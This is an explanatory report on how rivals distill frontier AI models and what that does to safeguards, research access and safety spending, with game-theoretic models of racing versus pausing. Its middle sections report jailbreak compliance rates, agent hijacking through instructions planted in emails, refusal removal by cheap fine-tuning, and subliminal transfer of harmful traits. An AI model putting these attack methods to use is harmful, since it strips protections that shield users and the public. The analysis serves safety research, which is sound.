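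Suppose four sellers each investigate when they see 10,000 near-identical prompts in a day. A copier that splits 30,000 prompts a day equally among them sends each only 7,500, so none investigates. If the sellers pooled their counts, they would see all 30,000 and investigate. But even perfect sharing of this data wouldn't catch a copier that buys other people's saved conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct querying.

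A copier that loses access to one model can switch to another, as Moonshot reportedly did when it moved on to Google's and Meta's models. One developer's restriction therefore sets the copier back only by the difference between the best model and the next best on sale. Only the developer that imposes the restriction annoys its customers, but every other developer also benefits if copiers fall behind, so each has some reason to let the others go first.

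### Legal limits on shared warnings

Sharing warnings would solve part of this problem, and some developers already do it. Anthropic shares technical signs of extraction with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum has started sharing information among its members, but xAI, which makes Grok, wasn't a member when CNAS published its report in June 2026.

Two areas of American law slow this down. Antitrust law makes competitors cautious about sharing information and acting on it together, since agreeing to refuse a customer can look like a boycott. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. But those measures were written with hacking and malicious software in mind, and it is unclear how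 far they apply to a copier who mostly sends ordinary requests to a commercial service.

The Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records, with an exception for disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. Nobody has settled whether that exception covers routine warnings across the industry, particularly those that mainly protect another company. CNAS wants the two agencies to confirm that companies may share account details, network addresses and patterns of behaviour, as long as they leave out the content of messages and honest users' personal information.

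CNAS also suggests sharing hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and recovering a long prompt from its hash is practically impossible. By comparing hashes, two companies could learn that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Technology companies already use hashes to identify terrorist material. But a standard hash changes completely when one word changes, and copiers vary their prompts. The companies would have to hash the part that stays the same or use a method that tolerates small differences.

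### Costs to researchers and customers

The same restrictions also deprive outside researchers of useful evidence. Token probabilities help them measure a model's confidence, or whether it has memorised a particular text. Prefilling lets them test how a model behaves after it has started to comply with a harmful request. The full reasoning can reveal faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, or a comment that the prompt looks like a test. Researchers who have only a summary will miss these details if the developer's software leaves them out.

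Hidden countermeasures harm research more than announced ones. Someone testing Claude through Claude Code could have collected results from sessions whose instructions listed fake tools, without any way of knowing it.

Researchers also look like copiers to a monitoring system because they send many similar prompts, ask models to explain their reasoning and have models grade answers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every copying method it describes has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. If copiers are rare, even an accurate detector would flag mostly honest customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a copier, and the detector catches 95% of copiers but flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. The developer would have to investigate about eleven accounts for each copier it found, or ban many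 honest customers.

Monitoring normally requires the developer to keep some record of what customers send, which is a problem for businesses with confidential data. Anthropic now offers a system that combines automated monitoring with a promise not to retain customers' data, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The system's stated purpose is to catch misuse, not copying. If the developer keeps no data, investigators have less evidence to review when they discover a campaign months later.

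Developers could reduce the harm to research by giving trusted outsiders deeper access. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access. Under its scaling policy, outside reviewers may see almost everything in its risk reports and publish their criticism, but they can't reveal a model's design, cost or size. This lets a few people learn more than they could through any API, but everyone else has to trust them, and an academic with an unusual question may never be given access.

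Public disclosure has declined too. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the questions and the companies covered changed. Developers were especially secretive about their training data and computing. These details would help a rival build a model, and the rival couldn't learn them directly from an existing model's answers.

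Developers may publish less because they fear rivals or lawsuits over training data, but the index doesn't establish the cause. Anthropic says it removes material from the public version of its safety roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. In its risk reports, it has promised to mark each redaction and try to give a brief reason.

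## What cheap copying does to spending on safety

A frontier developer trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, monitors how customers use them and tests each one before release. If a rival can copy a model's abilities without these precautions, the dangerous ones may spread with less protection. Copying may also leave the original developer with less money or time for precautions on its next model.

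### Do copies keep the original's safeguards?

Some safeguards are habits that a model learns in training, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Developers also run programs that screen prompts and answers, and employ staff who close suspicious accounts. A copier that trains its own model on the original's answers gets neither the programs nor the staff. The copy can learn to refuse, but only if the copier sends harmful requests and trains it on the refusals. A copier that wants coding skills has little reason to do this.

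Anthropic asserted in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but gave no test results. Sokhansanj considers it an open question whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. Experiments on small models have had mixed results. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text, apparently because they learned its caution along with its style. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken refusals a model already has. A copier that starts from a well-behaved open-weight model may therefore accidentally remove some of that model's safeguards, no matter who wrote the training examples.

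The original model's refusals also limit what a copier can collect, as Zhipu found when it tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable 5. But a copy can become dangerous without training on dangerous answers, because much of the skill that makes a model good at programming also applies to hacking.

Government tests show that some Chinese models have weak safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When tested with a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on that model were also 12 times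 as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the data they were working on. In this kind of attack, which CAISI calls agent hijacking, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email so that an agent reading it sends out the user's private data.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its safeguards and security as "mixed" and its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

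These tests measure finished models, so they can't show whether distillation caused the weaknesses. DeepSeek may have done less safety training. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model on a teacher model's answers and another on human answers to the same prompts, then compare how often each copy refuses harmful requests.

### Hidden traits and removable safeguards

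A student can also inherit traits that nobody can see in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone. The student named the owl its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

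The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so a Chinese model with its own base is unlikely to absorb Claude's hidden traits, good or bad. The risk is greater for a company that distils one version of an open-weight model into another. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and hidden traits could be one cause.

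For open-weight models, it may hardly matter whether safeguards survive distillation, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service. OpenAI can screen the data customers send to that service, but nobody can do this when people fine-tune downloaded weights on their own computers.

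In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated corporate networks, at about $42 per successful attack. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify or jailbreak it (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can detect and block dangerous requests. Moonshot gave up that control by publishing Kimi's weights, and would have lost it even if it had developed all of the model's skills itself. If Moonshot had kept a distilled model on its own servers, it could at least have monitored the model's users.

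### Does competition from copies shrink safety budgets?

A developer has a selfish reason to spend on safety, because an accident could cost it future sales. Copying weakens that reason by reducing those sales. The developer in the earlier example earns $2.6 billion from a model with a four-month lead, but $1.9 billion if copying cuts the lead to two months. Suppose a serious accident soon after release would wipe out that income. A test that makes the accident one percentage point less likely is then worth $26 million to the developer with a four-month lead, but $19 million with a two-month lead. If the test costs $22 million, it pays for itself only with the longer lead.

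Cutting safety work, though, would do little to help the developer compete with a copier on cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a frontier developer puts 5% of its computing into safety research. If safety took the same share of the $5 billion estimated earlier for a generation of models, it would cost $250 million. The laboratory in the copying budgets spends $4.7 billion less than the original developer, so dropping all safety work would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Screening programs are a partial exception, because they run on every query and add to the price of each answer.

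Delaying a release for testing can cost a developer more than the tests themselves. The delay costs much less when rivals rely on copying the model, because they can't start until it is released. Rivals that build their own models therefore give the developer more reason to shorten testing than copiers do.

Competition can also push safety spending up. Business customers have good reason to pay for an agent that attackers can't easily hijack, and a copy with DeepSeek's record would lose some of that business. But the House committee found that American companies use Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, which suggests that many buyers don't put security first. Customers also have little reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit other people, such as refusing to help design a biological weapon. Falling profits would threaten those protections most,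 unless the law required them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies can also compete to be safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that companies can adopt safety methods that others publish, which makes these methods cheap to copy too. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

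Very little spending data is available to settle the matter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks, but gives no figure. Gan's 5% is an assumption for a scenario, not an estimate of what any company spends. The figures given earlier from Anthropic's filings don't separate safety from other spending.

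Even good data on safety spending over time would be hard to interpret, because safety budgets also change for reasons unrelated to copying. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, and in May 2024 it dissolved the team responsible. Both decisions came before the extraction campaigns that the US agencies date to late 2024. The claim that copying reduces safety budgets therefore rests on economic reasoning, as do most of the arguments against it.

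### Are developers less willing to wait?

There is better evidence on whether developers slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories experience that pressure firsthand, but the statement doesn't distinguish between rivals who copy and rivals who advance independently.

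In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

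On those figures, six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but no more than a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. American rivals were therefore more likely than Chinese ones to overtake Anthropic during the delay. Chinese developers that rely on Claude's answers could still learn from the models already on sale, but not from the new one until Anthropic had trained and released it.

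RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that stronger defences against distillation have made Anthropic and OpenAI less worried about Chinese rivals, and so more willing to wait. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei does argue that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei doesn't attribute the delay to better defences, so that link is RogerDearnaley's guess.

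The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have used its computers for later training stages anyway. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Reuters report. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to the rules Amodei proposed for the whole industry.

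Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Such a rule could in principle favour copiers. If Anthropic sold a new model on the day it finished training, a rival could use it for research before Anthropic did. But developers usually release models later than that. SemiAnalysis estimated a gap of about 114 days between the end of training and release for the model behind Fable 5, so even a 90-day wait would have ended before customers got access.

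### How much time the waits would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates it.

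Repeated waits have a larger effect. If developers applied the 14-day rule to each new model while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers can carry on with the previous AI model during a wait, and it is only slightly worse, which limits the delay.

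All these numbers come from one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They suggest that Anthropic has so far given up little time, so a developer's willingness to wait a few weeks is weak evidence that it would wait long enough to matter. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

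### When two rivals choose between racing and waiting

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking companies would slow down voluntarily. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

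In the simplest version, the risk has the same value $\lambda$ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The result then depends on two thresholds:

| Risk | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing, but not lasting joint restraint |
| Between the thresholds | Either racing or restraint |
| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Restraint, but not an unconditional race |

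With $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between these values, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If a company expects its rival to race whatever happens, it prefers to race too, but restraint can last if each expects the other to respond in kind.

This model doesn't include copying, because the follower learns nothing from the leader. Copying might still raise $\beta$ if it made the two companies' products more alike, since each would then lose more when the other advanced. At $\beta = 1.5$, the lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the upper one stays at 1. Closer competition would then make joint restraint possible at lower levels of risk, because two evenly matched companies gain little by advancing together. But it wouldn't ensure restraint, because racing would remain just as stable.

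Delaying a model's release to keep copiers away makes restraint harder, because rivals find it harder to trust that the developer has slowed down. If a company can hide its progress for a time $L$, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival responds. With $g = 0.5$ and a model hidden for 114 days, that lead is 57 days of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could solve this trust problem by reporting on unreleased models, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

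### When the follower learns from the leader

Gan's model does include a follower that learns from the leader. The follower's speed is

$$a + \delta G$$

where $a$ is the progress from its own research, $G$ is the gap between the two, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, $G$ shrinks and the follower has less and less to learn. With constant $a$ and $\delta$, it catches up after

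$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the result depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress originally came from the leader. The follower starts six months behind and at the same speed in every row:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Time to catch a leader that stops | How long an agreement to pause can last |
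|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 months |
| None | 6.0 months | No agreement possible |

A leader can therefore wait twice as long when its rival mostly learns from it as when the rival is independent. Blocking the learning slows the follower, which gives the leader even more time. Halving $\delta$ in the first row raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

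The last column covers an agreement in which two countries pause and pay to monitor each other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work would catch up. Deterring this would require more monitoring. With Gan's numbers, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, it could last 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

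Gan chose the 81% to fit the AI Futures Project's assumption that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. It doesn't measure how much Chinese developers copy, and it covers every way of learning from a leader, including published research. The model also has only one leader. In reality, Anthropic couldn't stop for a year just because Moonshot depended on Claude, since OpenAI and Google would overtake it.

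In this model, the leader can even increase the danger by waiting when its follower doesn't. Gan tests a rule much like Anthropic's, which requires the leader to use an older model for its research. Ignoring the follower, the rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But if the follower races at full speed, the rule raises the chance that either developer causes one from 80% to 87%, because the follower, which has done less safety research, can catch up when both have very capable models. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. That direction depends partly on how fast the follower could advance by itself, which nobody has measured for any Chinese developer.
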